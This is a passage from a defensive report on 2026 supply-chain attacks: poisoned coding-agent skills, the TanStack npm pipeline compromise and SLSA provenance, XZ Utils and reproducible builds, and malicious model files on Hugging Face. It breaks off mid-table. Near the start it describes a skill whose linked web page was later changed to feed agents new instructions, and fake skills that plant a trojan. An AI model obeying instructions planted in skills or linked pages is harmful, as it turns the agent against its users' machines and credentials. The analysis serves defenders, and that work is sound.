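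Reviewing each release, as ClawScan does, works better against this than a single check at submission, because a reviewer can compare the new version with the old one and should notice if an email tool adds a recipient. Users can also keep a version they have already checked and confirm its hash, which would have protected people using an earlier version of postmark-mcp. Neither measure would have worked against AIR's skill, because its files and hash stayed the same while the page it relied on changed. To stop that attack, a scanner would have to check outside links repeatedly, or the agent would have to refuse to act on instructions from them.

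Some malicious skills still pass with the harmful file already inside. On 26 November 2026, AIR described a campaign that had been running since July, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026). The attacker published supposedly improved copies of popular skills for coding agents. Each copy included a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, and the updater loaded a malicious file placed beside it. The updater's signature was valid but did not cover the malicious file.

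AIR found the malicious files in 487 public repositories. Of these, 413 were forks, which are copies of another repository, so the total overstates the attack's reach. But the attacker had used a stolen GitHub token to put the files into 20 real developers' repositories. One of the malicious skills was still listed on the registry skills.sh, where it had passed three independent security audits.

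## TanStack, May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 npm packages from TanStack, an open-source project that makes JavaScript libraries for building websites. They published through the project's own pipeline, so these versions had genuine provenance attestations, whereas the malicious versions of Nx and Cline had none. A user who checked TanStack's attestations would have found the right repository, the right workflow and a valid signature.

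### How a package gets its attestation

A project on GitHub describes its pipeline in workflow files, which tell GitHub's build service, GitHub Actions, what to run and when. The trusted publishing setting, which Datadog Security Labs describes as a policy on who may publish what and from where, names one of these files. TanStack's setting named the release workflow in its repository TanStack/router. A normal release then works like this:

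1. A maintainer merges a change into the main branch, and GitHub starts the release workflow.
2. The workflow asks GitHub for its identity token, which records the branch and commit as well as the repository and workflow.
3. npm checks the token against the maintainers' settings and returns a short-lived credential.
4. Sigstore accepts the same kind of token. Its certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a new signing key to the identity in the token. The pipeline signs the attestation with that key, and Sigstore adds the signature to a permanent public log.
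5. npm publishes the package together with its attestation.

The pipeline's identity is therefore enough to both publish and sign a package. Anyone who can use that identity during a run can publish their own package with a valid attestation.

npm also ignores some of what the token contains. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026), npm checks the organisation, the repository and the workflow's filename, but not the branch. Maintainers who want to restrict releases to one branch have to set up a GitHub environment, a group of settings with its own rules, and add its name to npm's configuration. This step is optional, and PyPI works the same way.

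### What the attestation records

SLSA defines the format of the attestation. Its most useful fields for a user are these:

| Field | What it records | What a user can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | The files that the build produced, with their hashes | Whether the downloaded file has the same hash |
| Builder ID | The platform that ran the build | Whether the project normally uses this platform |
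| External parameters | Inputs that someone outside the platform chose, such as the repository and branch | Whether these are the expected ones |
| Resolved dependencies | Things the build fetched, including the exact commit of the source | Whether the commit exists in the public repository |
| Invocation ID and times | Which run it was, and when it started and finished | What the logs of that run show |

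The user's software should also check that the signer is allowed to sign for the builder. GitHub, for example, can sign for builds on GitHub Actions but not for builds on Google's service. SLSA requires users to verify the external parameters, because outsiders control them, and recommends rejecting any unrecognised ones.

The attestation's list of dependencies may be incomplete, even at the highest SLSA level. The attestation also doesn't directly record what a build took from a cache, a store of files that earlier runs saved to speed up later ones. The malicious code at TanStack came in through a cache. Users have to rely on the platform to stop caches from changing the result.

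### The SLSA build levels

SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels.

| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of how the project built the package | Mistakes, though an attacker can easily forge the record |
| 2 | A hosted platform that creates and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates runs from one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build |

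SLSA uses older attacks to explain why both kinds of tampering matter. At the software-testing company Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place where users downloaded the company's tool. Provenance would have shown that the file hadn't come from the usual build, and it could have shown the same at Cline.

The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, was harder to detect. Attackers got into the build platform of SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, and installed a program that added malicious code during each build. A reviewer could have read all the source code without finding it. SLSA lists SolarWinds among the attacks its framework could have prevented, but in a more specific entry it claims only that the higher levels would have made the attack more difficult. The weaker claim seems right, because a platform can still fail to meet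 level 3's requirements.

Level 2 is useful because an attacker who registers an impostor package can't produce provenance from the genuine project's repository. But according to SLSA, users at level 2 still have to trust every developer who can influence the pipeline, while at level 3 they trust the platform instead. GitHub projects can currently reach level 3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

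### Six minutes on 11 May

SLSA's account of the attack describes three weaknesses that the attacker used in sequence.

TanStack had an automated job that ran the code in pull requests, including those from strangers, with the repository's own privileges. Outsiders' code should never have had those privileges. The attacker made a renamed copy of the repository on 10 May and opened a harmless-looking pull request from it, and the job ran the code hidden inside.

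That job shared a cache with the release workflow. The attacker's code put altered files in the cache, where they stayed until the next release. Cline's issue helper and nightly release job had shared stored files in much the same way.

Maintainers then merged unrelated changes, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files, which ran the attacker's code. That code took the identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm. The attacker never stole a publish token or changed the workflow file.

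GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026) puts the releases between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. Each of the 42 packages received two malicious versions a few minutes apart, which fits SLSA's finding that the packages came from two separate runs.

Both runs failed because the malicious code broke TanStack's tests. The workflow therefore skipped its own publishing step, according to devtake. But the attacker's code had already published the packages.

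### Twenty minutes to detection

The broken tests helped people notice the attack. TanStack acknowledges in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) that the attack could otherwise have gone undetected for much longer. TanStack's own systems raised no alarm, and outsiders told the project about the attack.

Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* says that an external researcher found the malicious versions within 20 to 26 minutes, and that the maintainers deprecated them within the hour. Deprecating a version on npm only adds a warning, so people could still install them. devtake reports that npm's rules prevented the maintainers from withdrawing the versions immediately because other packages depended on them. The files stayed available for hours, until npm's security team removed them that evening.

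NewMaxx (2026), in *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)*, gives about 12.7 million weekly downloads for TanStack's React router alone. At that rate, people and build systems would have downloaded it roughly 25,000 times in just 20 minutes, though many of those downloads would have been older, clean versions.

### The spread to other projects

The malware was part of a new wave of Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that had spread through SAP's packages and coding agents' settings in April. It again stole credentials, and it tried to publish infected versions of other packages the victim maintained.

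SLSA says the worm reached more than 170 packages. NewMaxx, citing Aikido and Snyk, counted at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions by 12 May, but warns that counts differed between trackers and were still changing. Neither source specifies whether its total includes TanStack's 42 packages. News reports can also seem to disagree because some count packages and others count versions.

The compromised packages included 65 from the automation company UiPath and the libraries that programs use to call Mistral AI's models, on both npm and PyPI. The worm also reached guardrails-ai, a Python library that checks language model output. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that the wave later spread to AntV, a group of packages from China's Ant Group.

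### What happened at Grafana

Grafana Labs, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, ran the malicious code at 19:21, before the attackers had finished publishing. A researcher raised the alarm 20 minutes later, too late to prevent this, but a rule to wait a day before accepting new versions would have prevented it.

According to Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), the company replaced the leaked credentials but missed one. On 14 May, someone began using that credential to copy all of the company's repositories. An extortion demand followed on the evening of 15 May, and Grafana's security team learned of it the next morning. The company refused to pay.

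Much of Grafana's code was already public. The copied material also included private code for internal tools and some cloud features, and business contacts' names and email addresses. Grafana Labs found no unauthorised access to customers' production systems. Outside investigators from Mandiant found no evidence of tampering in the software the company delivers to users.

The codebase also "was not altered", according to the review. This most likely refers to the products and not to every repository, because the review's timeline includes a malicious commit on 14 May and the company's reversal of the attacker's code changes by 17 May.

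Because Grafana Labs had missed one credential, it suspended all its GitHub applications and froze non-critical code changes for eight days. Staff audited 280 applications, scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and did thousands of code reviews. Cline had made a similar mistake in February.

### Whether the attackers defeated level 3

Several reports said the TanStack packages had valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations. If so, the attackers got past the strictest level SLSA currently defines.

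SLSA disputes this. The signatures were valid, but npm's built-in provenance meets level 2, not level 3. At level 3, the platform must prevent builds from planting false entries in a cache that another build uses, reaching the platform's signing secrets, or influencing later builds. TanStack's pipeline met none of these requirements, and SLSA concludes that a level 3 platform would have blocked this attack route.

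SLSA has an interest in defending its framework, but it is right about what the framework requires. Level 3 calls for controls that "prevent runs from influencing one another, even within the same project". Level 2 is much less demanding, and forging provenance at that level takes a deliberate attack, "though this may be easy to perform".

An attestation has no field for its level, which depends on the platform named in the builder ID, so a user has to look up what that platform guarantees. The TanStack attestations named GitHub's standard hosted build machines, and a reader could easily have assumed that a valid attestation from a well-known platform met the highest standard.

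This answer is of limited help to npm users, because they automatically get Level 2 when a public project uses trusted publishing, and Level 2 did not protect them here. The SLSA project also acknowledges that the job that ran strangers' code was outside the framework's scope. An attacker could have used the same weakness to steal credentials, for example, whatever level the release build had reached.

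No SLSA level requires checking whether the code is malicious. OWASP's *From 0 to SLSA Level 3* proposes testing for level 3 by checking whether an attacker who fully compromises a build job can still produce a trusted attestation. At TanStack, the attacker could. But even at level 3, someone who gets malicious code into the build another way, perhaps through a compromised dependency, could receive an accurate attestation for a harmful file. OWASP's test is therefore best understood as a test of whether an attacker can falsify the attestation, which level 3 makes very difficult.

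### Which checks would have raised an alarm

The attack on Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June also produced valid attestations, but one of their fields was wrong. BoostSecurity found that someone using a maintainer's GitHub account had created temporary branches, each with a fake release workflow. The fake workflow had the same filename as the real one, so npm accepted its releases. The attacker never touched Red Hat's main branch, which was protected.

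| Check | TanStack, 11 May | Red Hat, 1 June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is there a valid attestation? | Passes | Passes |
| Did the expected platform build it? | Passes | Passes |
| Is it the expected repository? | Passes | Passes |
| Is it the expected workflow file? | Passes | Passes |
| Is it the release branch? | Passes | Raises an alarm |
| Did the run finish successfully? | Raises an alarm | Not reported |

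In the Red Hat attack, a user could have found the problem in the attestation. One attestation listed a branch that had existed for about a second, and that record remains in Sigstore's public log even though npm has removed the package. BoostSecurity published its analysis while it was still investigating, and it inferred Red Hat's npm settings from what the attacker had managed to do. But the branch names are public evidence, and they are a good reason to check the branch as well as the repository.

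Khan, who found the flaw at Cline, told BoostSecurity that trusted publishing "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token". PATs are personal access tokens, which let programs act as a GitHub user. Khan's criticism is a little too harsh, because a project can restrict releases to a protected branch or require a person to approve them. But it fits the Red Hat case, where neither safeguard seems to have been in place.

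Every field in the TanStack attestation was what a careful user would have expected. The warning sign was that new packages had appeared on npm even though both runs had failed. Standard SLSA tools don't check how a run ended. SLSA says monitoring for packages published from failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened the exposure window by hours.

The check could plausibly have detected the attack within minutes, but it is doubtful that this would have saved hours. Outsiders found the attack in about 20 minutes, and the maintainers deprecated the versions within an hour. The files remained available after that because of npm's rules on withdrawing them, which a faster alarm wouldn't have changed. The check would be more useful for a less popular project, where outsiders might not be looking.

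Registries would also struggle to use a failed run as grounds for automatic blocking, because a run can fail after it has published good packages, for example if the connection drops halfway through a large release. A more careful attacker would also have avoided breaking the tests. SLSA acknowledges that someone who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can produce provenance that passes every check.

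SLSA also has newer levels for source code, which record whether a change went through the project's required reviews. They wouldn't have helped here, because the malicious code was never in the main branch. An independent rebuild from the same source could have exposed the attack, since the rebuilder wouldn't have used TanStack's cache.

SLSA suggests that a trusted verifier could check a package's attestations once and publish a signed summary for others to use. Checking would then take much less work, but a verifier that looked only at the builder, repository and workflow would still have approved the TanStack packages.

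In September 2026, Mascellino reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* that the security company CloudSEK had linked another campaign to a compromised npm package with valid provenance.

### New defaults at GitHub

TanStack admitted that it had been careless in using a kind of trigger that GitHub had warned about for years, which let strangers' code run. According to heise online, the project removed that trigger, turned off its caches and pinned the outside components in its workflows to exact versions. It also considered restricting pull requests.

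In June 2026, GitHub changed some of its defaults to make other projects less exposed. Its standard component for fetching source code no longer fetches from a stranger's copy of the repository under commonly exploited triggers, unless the maintainers explicitly allow it. GitHub also stopped less trusted workflows from changing caches that other workflows use. It says this closes a common route by which attackers could use a minor weakness to reach publishing credentials.

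The cache change addresses the central step of the TanStack attack, even if maintainers don't know about cache poisoning. Despite years of warnings, a project with millions of weekly downloads was still vulnerable to that step, so safer defaults will probably protect more projects than further warnings would. These defaults don't make GitHub Actions a level 3 platform, though, because level 3 also requires the platform to prevent builds from accessing signing secrets.

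### Abandoned repository names

The TanStack attackers had to get inside a working pipeline. In October 2026, Bloom Security described a flaw in npm's trusted publishing that could have let an attacker publish without getting inside a pipeline or stealing a credential.

Every GitHub repository has a permanent number and a name that its owner can change. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) explains that npm identified a repository by its name until the repository had published its first version. If a maintainer set up trusted publishing, never used it, and later renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could create a new repository under the old name, and npm would accept releases from it.

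Bloom tested the whole attack on a package of its own. The resulting release had a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository. That repository had taken over the project's old name, so a user who compared the attestation with npm's settings would have seen matching names. Someone who knew the project had moved might have noticed.

Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that more than 1,500 packages were vulnerable. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were probably obscure. GitHub already blocks strangers from reusing the names of some popular repositories, but Bloom says it counted only packages whose old repository names were available. Myers said it is unknown whether anyone had exploited the flaw.

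Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. Bloom says that GitHub last replied on 8 July and did not answer six later messages. On 2 October, GitHub announced that each new trusted publishing configuration would expire after 48 hours unless the project used it to publish successfully. The first successful release ties the configuration to the repository's permanent number.

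This is a sensible fix, because the attack depended on configurations that people had set up and forgotten. A repository could still change hands within the 48 hours, but an attacker would need very good timing. Zorz notes that GitHub did not say in its statement whether configurations that had already published before the change are also tied to the permanent number.

npm also began to reject identity tokens from workflows that a comment on an issue or pull request had triggered. It already rejected those from the pull request trigger that the TanStack attacker had used to get in. Neither rule would have stopped the TanStack releases, because the attacker took the token from a normal release run on the main branch.

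Bloom argues that AI agents make flaws like this more dangerous because they install packages without a person looking at each one. It estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical machine and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting dependencies. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, also gives a figure of two to three direct installations a day on developers' machines, or fewer than 100 a month. The two figures for developers' machines are consistent only if the daily figure is per agent, since a developer's machine may run five or more agents.

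Bloom also says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. An attacker could have hijacked that package, but there is no public evidence that anyone had.

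## XZ Utils, 2024: what reproducible builds can and cannot reveal

At TanStack, an accurate record of the pipeline did not show that someone had tampered with the build. A rebuild checks the output itself, since a second party builds the same source and compares the files. What this check can reveal depends on which copy of the source is used. In 2024, the official release archive of the compression software XZ Utils contained a backdoor. Anyone who rebuilt the software from that archive would have reproduced the backdoor, but comparing the archive with the public repository could have exposed it.

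### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin maintained XZ Utils as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch. A second patch, sent a month later, appeared to fix a problem with reproducible builds. Russ Cox lists these steps in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

Between April and June 2022, posters using two other names, Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens, complained on the mailing list about slow progress and urged Collin to hand the project over. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do. Many of the addresses used in the campaign appear nowhere else online, even in leaked data, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

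By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and published their first release in March 2023. On 23 February 2024, 28 months after the first patch, they added the backdoor's code to the repository, disguised as test files. Version 5.6.0 followed the next day and version 5.6.1 on 9 March. On the Linux systems it targeted, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands through SSH, the remote login service, without logging in.

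Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, found the backdoor because logins on his Debian test systems had become slow. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) reports that a failed login took 0.8 seconds, up from 0.3. Freund warned Debian privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day. Few Linux distributions had adopted the malicious versions by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release editions.

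### A build file missing from the repository

Many projects publish each release as an archive containing the source code and some extra files, and Linux distributions often build their packages from these archives. XZ's repository contained the code hidden in the test files, but Freund found that the altered build file needed to activate it existed only in the release archives. This file extracted the hidden code and inserted it into the compression library.

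Extra files in an archive are normal. Malka (2025) writes in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that maintainers add ready-made manuals and configuration scripts so that users need fewer tools to build the software. Cox points out that XZ's archives contained many legitimate build files that were not in the repository, so one more was not suspicious in itself.

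Debian built its package from the archive. A rebuilder who did the same would have run the altered build file and produced a matching copy of the backdoored library. The archive's signature was also valid, because Jia Tan had signed it.

Comparing the archive with the repository would have listed the altered file among many harmless ones. *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by a Debian developer, notes that XZ's archive contains a sizeable amount of pregenerated configuration. A reviewer would have had to trace each extra file to its origin. This would have exposed the altered file, since Freund found that the standard copy of the build file lacked the malicious line.

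Malka, a developer of the Linux distribution NixOS, proposes building the software twice, once from the archive and once from the repository, and comparing the finished libraries. Harmless extra files in the archive should not affect the result. When he tried this on XZ, the two libraries were identical for both a clean version and the backdoored one, because the backdoor installed itself only when someone was building a package in Debian's or Red Hat's format. When Malka imitated that condition, the library built from the archive was about 48 kilobytes larger than the one built from the repository.

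Freund suspects that the attacker added this condition to hinder investigators. It would also have hidden the backdoor from anyone who rebuilt the package on the wrong system, so the comparison has to run under the same conditions a distribution uses to build its packages.

Some projects now make their archives checkable. Malka cites the database PostgreSQL, whose archives anyone can regenerate from the repository. Josefsson (2025), in *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, set up a pipeline that does this continuously, at first only for his own releases. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), Debian gained a related service, Debaudit, which checks source packages before anyone builds them. Checking that Debian's copy matched the project's archive would not have exposed the XZ attack, because the project's own archive was malicious.

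It can be hard even to find the point in a repository's history that matches a released archive. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of 2,984 popular Python packages. Matching archives to the repository by version label seemed to work for 85% of them. Checking the rest would have meant reviewing over 10 million code changes, but the study reduced this to under 65,000 by matching content instead.

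All of these comparisons depend on the repository being clean. Jia Tan could have put the build file there too. The archive and repository would then have matched, and only somebody reading the code could have found the backdoor.

### How rebuilders compare results

When Debian builds a package, it records the versions of the tools and libraries it used. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Levsen, 2026) explains how the service reproduce.debian.net uses these records. Its software, rebuilderd, recreates the original environment from an archive of old packages, builds the package again and compares the result with the file Debian distributes.

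The two files often differ for mundane reasons. Levsen's list of common causes is mostly timestamps, followed by build paths. Many tools write the current time, or the name of the folder they ran in, into their output. Others process files in whatever order the disk returns them, or include random values. If a project does not specify exact versions of its build tools and dependencies, a rebuild a month later may use newer ones that produce slightly different files. Developers can remove most of these differences by giving the tools a fixed date, sorting the files and pinning every version. A program called diffoscope unpacks two mismatched files and shows where they differ.

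A single rebuilder could also be compromised or dishonest. Levsen asks his audience whether they want to trust only him, and invites others to run their own rebuilders. He counted five or six for Debian in May 2026. A month later, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration in which a Debian machine won't install a package until enough independent rebuilders have signed a statement that they reproduced it. The demonstration uses two rebuilders, and every dependency must pass the same check. This could block a bad package before it is installed, whereas most rebuild services only publish results for people to look up.

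Several rebuilders can still get the same bad result if they share a compromised tool. Ken Thompson described the extreme case in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A malicious compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, could add a backdoor to other programs and copy the malicious code into each new version of itself. The attacker could then delete that code from the compiler's source, and everyone who rebuilt with the compiler would still get the backdoor. David A. Wheeler's dissertation describes a test for this called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean and its build is reproducible, the second result will be identical to it, so a difference would call for investigation. The test would miss the backdoor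 only if the unrelated compiler contained a matching one, which would be very hard to arrange.

### Debian's figures

In May 2026, reproduce.debian.net could rebuild 97.2% of the packages for ordinary Intel and AMD computers in forky, Debian's next release, and 98.3% of the packages that work on any type of processor. An older test, which deliberately varies the conditions between two builds, gives 95.4% for Intel and AMD, according to Reproducible Builds.

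That month, the Debian Release Team's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the next release if rebuilders cannot reproduce it, and holds back an update to an existing package if it is no longer reproducible. Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that maintainers could ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

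The rule about updates is probably the more useful one against attacks, because when a package that has matched for years stops matching, there is a specific change to investigate. The rule would not have stopped the XZ attack, though, since the backdoored package would have matched as well as its predecessors.

Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. The July report from Reproducible Builds summarises a test of 18,904 versions of Android apps that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced. The researchers could still rebuild 83%, and 94% of those rebuilds were identical to the originals, so about 78% of the versions remained reproducible. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures.

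### Rebuilding npm and PyPI packages

Debian builds its packages on its own machines, so it has a record to rebuild from. On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the finished file. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes reproducible packages from verifiable ones. A package is verifiable only if an outsider can also work out which source, tools and instructions produced it.

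Solarin and colleagues tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages on npm, PyPI and two other registries. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published file, ignoring harmless differences in packaging and documentation. Those percentages exclude packages that the researchers could not rebuild, so the share of the sample that an outsider can verify is lower. The sample also excluded packages with no link to a public repository, which nobody could have checked this way.

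The largest obstacle was finding the exact version of the source. Provenance attestations helped, but only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had one, depending on the registry. An attestation can also point to the wrong commit. *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026) describes an attestation for the Python package freezegun that pointed to the commit that started the release, but the project updated its version number in the next commit. One rebuilding tool followed the attestation and built the previous version.

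Google launched its own rebuilding service, OSS Rebuild, in July 2025. Suozzo (2025), in *Introducing OSS Rebuild*, said it had provenance for thousands of packages from npm, PyPI and Rust's registry, Crates.io. This provenance meets SLSA Build Level 3, one level above npm's own attestations, and requires no work from the packages' maintainers. The service covers only the most popular packages in each registry, according to Google's *OSS Rebuild* page. Google does not appear to have published a more recent count.

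Dietrich and White ran OSS Rebuild's software themselves on 10,449 releases of popular Python packages, leaving out those with compiled components.

| Result with OSS Rebuild's software | Releases | Share of all 10,449 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced a package | 5,908 | 56.5% |
| Identical to the published file, byte for byte | 1,131 | 10.8% |
| Equivalent once harmless differences are ignored | About 4,370 | About 42% |

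The last row uses a comparison tool that Dietrich and White built. Most of the variation it has to ignore comes from descriptive files, such as one naming the tool that made the package. Each such difference also changes the list of file hashes that a Python package contains.

OSS Rebuild failed on one version of LiteLLM, the library that attackers had compromised in March, because it did not support LiteLLM's build tool. OSS Rebuild may therefore be unable to rebuild even a popular package that handles many companies' model keys.

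On PyPI, a mismatch under strict comparison is very weak evidence of tampering, because about four in five completed rebuilds produce one. A looser comparison makes a mismatch more informative, but an attacker could try to hide a change in whatever the comparison ignores.

### Cline: a changed manifest

The attacker changed only the manifest of Cline 2.3.0, the file that lists the package's name, version and install scripts, by adding an instruction to install OpenClaw. The project's source had no such instruction, so a manifest rebuilt from it would have differed from the published one and revealed the change.

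The comparison would have needed some care, because harmless differences are common in manifests. Solarin and colleagues ignore some manifest fields in their loosest comparison, but only those that cannot run code, so an added install script should still count as a difference. A tool that skipped the manifest would have approved the release, since everything else in it was genuine.

The rebuilder would also have needed the source. If the repository had no version labelled 2.3.0, an automatic tool might have reported only that it could not find the source. That should be alarming for a project whose earlier releases were easy to match, but this failure is so common on npm that few people would notice.

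### TanStack: a poisoned build

The published TanStack packages would not have matched a clean rebuild. Independent rebuilders work on their own infrastructure, as SLSA points out, so they would not have used the project's poisoned cache.

The warning would have been clearest if TanStack's earlier releases had matched their rebuilds. If those releases had always differed slightly, somebody would have had to inspect the differences, though added malware is much easier to spot than a changed date. Solarin and colleagues rebuild packages with each registry's standard build commands rather than the project's own workflow, because that workflow might be compromised. But such a rebuild can fail when a project relies on unusual steps.

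The attack on Red Hat's packages three weeks later would have been a harder test, because its attestations named temporary branches that the attacker had created. A tool that took its source from the attestation could have rebuilt the package from the attacker's branch, and a match would then have proved as little as it would have for XZ. A rebuilder has to decide independently which source to trust, for instance by accepting only the protected main branch.

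Rebuilding is fast enough to help people who wait before updating. Dietrich and White's experiment ran two tools on one desktop-class computer and took about 24 days, or a little over three minutes per release. A service could have checked the TanStack packages well within a one-day delay, though that would still have been too late for Grafana. SLSA describes a stronger arrangement in which users install from the rebuilder's repository, so they never receive the original file. They would then have to trust the rebuilder and wait for it to build each version.

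There appears to be no report that a rebuilder detected the attack on Cline or the one on TanStack.

### Poisoned skills: nothing to rebuild

A skill usually consists of instructions and scripts that the agent uses exactly as the author wrote them. There is no build step, so rebuilding a poisoned skill just copies it, and the copy will match the original. A rebuild will also match for any package whose author put the malicious code in the public source.

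Comparing files can still help when an attacker has altered someone else's skill. Comparing the presentation skill that Liu and colleagues found with the original would immediately have shown the three added lines. But the reviewer would have to know which skill was the original, and comparison doesn't help with a skill that was malicious from the start.

### What arrives after installation

A rebuild checks only the files in the package. The script added to the Cline package fetched the newest version of OpenClaw from npm, so identical copies of the package could have installed different code at different times.

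Agents create more of these gaps because they read new text while they work. After AIR changed the documentation page that its test skill relied on, agents received different instructions, but a rebuild of the skill would have given the same result as before.

Many agents also send their requests to a model on somebody else's server. The server's operator can replace that model, or change the hidden instructions it receives, without altering any file on the user's machine. Comparing the agent distributed by the fake accelerator Apex with the original Oh My Pi code would have revealed that the agent sent its requests to a different server, but no comparison of the packages could have shown what that server would send back.

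## Hugging Face: malicious model files and tampered weights

Rebuilding a model is seldom practical, so anyone who downloads one has to rely on who published it and on what a scanner can find in the files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of Hugging Face's public model repositories, which numbered about 3.27 million at the time.

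A harmful model may contain ordinary malware in its files, or someone may have trained its weights to misbehave. Attackers have uploaded malware to Hugging Face many times, but almost everything known about weights trained to misbehave comes from experiments.

### How loading a model can run a program

A model in use sits in memory as a collection of Python objects, mostly large arrays of numbers. To share the model, a developer has to write these objects to a file, and Python's built-in way to do this is called pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which Python carries out as it loads the file.

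Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that one instruction in a pickle file can import a function and another can call it. Legitimate files use these instructions to rebuild complex objects, but an attacker who writes the file can choose a function that runs any command on the machine. The attacker's code then runs while the model is loading, before anyone has sent it a prompt.

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to avoid this. A safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of each array, followed by the numbers. It has no instruction for calling a function, so the loader only copies numbers into memory. According to Düzgün, the loader also rejects a file if the listed arrays don't fill it exactly, which leaves no room for a hidden program at the end.

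Many models still use pickle, though it has become less dangerous. Since version 2.6, PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has by default refused to load anything except weights from a pickle file. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) notes that this setting blocks the malicious pickles in a recent attack. The setting doesn't help people who run older versions or turn it off.

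### JFrog's 100 models

In early 2024, JFrog reported in *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* that about 100 models had harmful payloads, not counting false positives. But it said most of the "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug hunters trying to show that they could run code, for example by opening the calculator. JFrog told a reporter that 10 of the models were "truly malicious", according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*. Ten is probably the better estimate of real attacks.

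Even in the worst cases, it was unclear whether the intent was malicious. One model connected to an outside server and gave the server's operator control of the user's machine. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and the page of a nearly identical model had a warning not to download it. JFrog suspects that researchers published both models, and says they should not have released a working backdoor. JFrog connected a decoy machine to the server, but nobody sent a command before the connection ended a day later.

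Protect AI, a security company that scans models for Hugging Face, had flagged 51,700 models by April 2025, a much larger figure, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. Its scanner treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever the author's intention, so the figure counts risky files rather than attacks.

Some later pickle files did carry working malware. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that downloaded remote access trojans when loaded.

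### Files that escaped the scanners

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanners had not flagged. Hugging Face checked pickle files with Picklescan, which compared the functions in a file against a list of dangerous ones. The attacker had compressed these files in an unusual format, which is probably why Picklescan missed them.

ReversingLabs also found a more basic problem with Picklescan, which checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. The files were broken at a point after the malicious code, so Picklescan stopped with an error. Python runs each instruction as it reads it, so it would have run the malicious code before reaching the fault.

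Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to handle broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a proof of concept. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files because of their unusual compression, so few people are likely to have run the code by accident.

Hugging Face now uses several scanners. It runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time somebody changes the repository (Hugging Face, *Malware Scanning*). Cisco has updated ClamAV to cover AI model files. Picklescan checks for dangerous imports. JFrog's tool is meant to determine what any code in a model does, since such code isn't always malicious (Hugging Face, *Third-party scanner*). VirusTotal (2025) announced that its results would also appear on file pages.

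Hugging Face warns users when a scanner finds an unsafe file, according to its documentation. JFrog noted in 2024 that users could still download flagged files. A warning is reasonable for a file that merely contains code, but it leaves the decision to users who may not be able to judge the risk.

Even with more scanners, some malicious files can go undetected. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security company uploaded a malicious pickle file to a test repository and no scanner flagged it. Large files may also go unscanned. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, cites Hugging Face's documentation as limiting the malware scan to files under 2 GB, and many language models are larger than that. However, Hugging Face also says that it scans every file.

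### Malware outside the weights

In 2026, attackers often put the harmful part somewhere other than a pickle file.

| Case | Where the harmful part was | What set it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake OpenAI model, May | A script next to the model | The user ran the script, as the instructions said |
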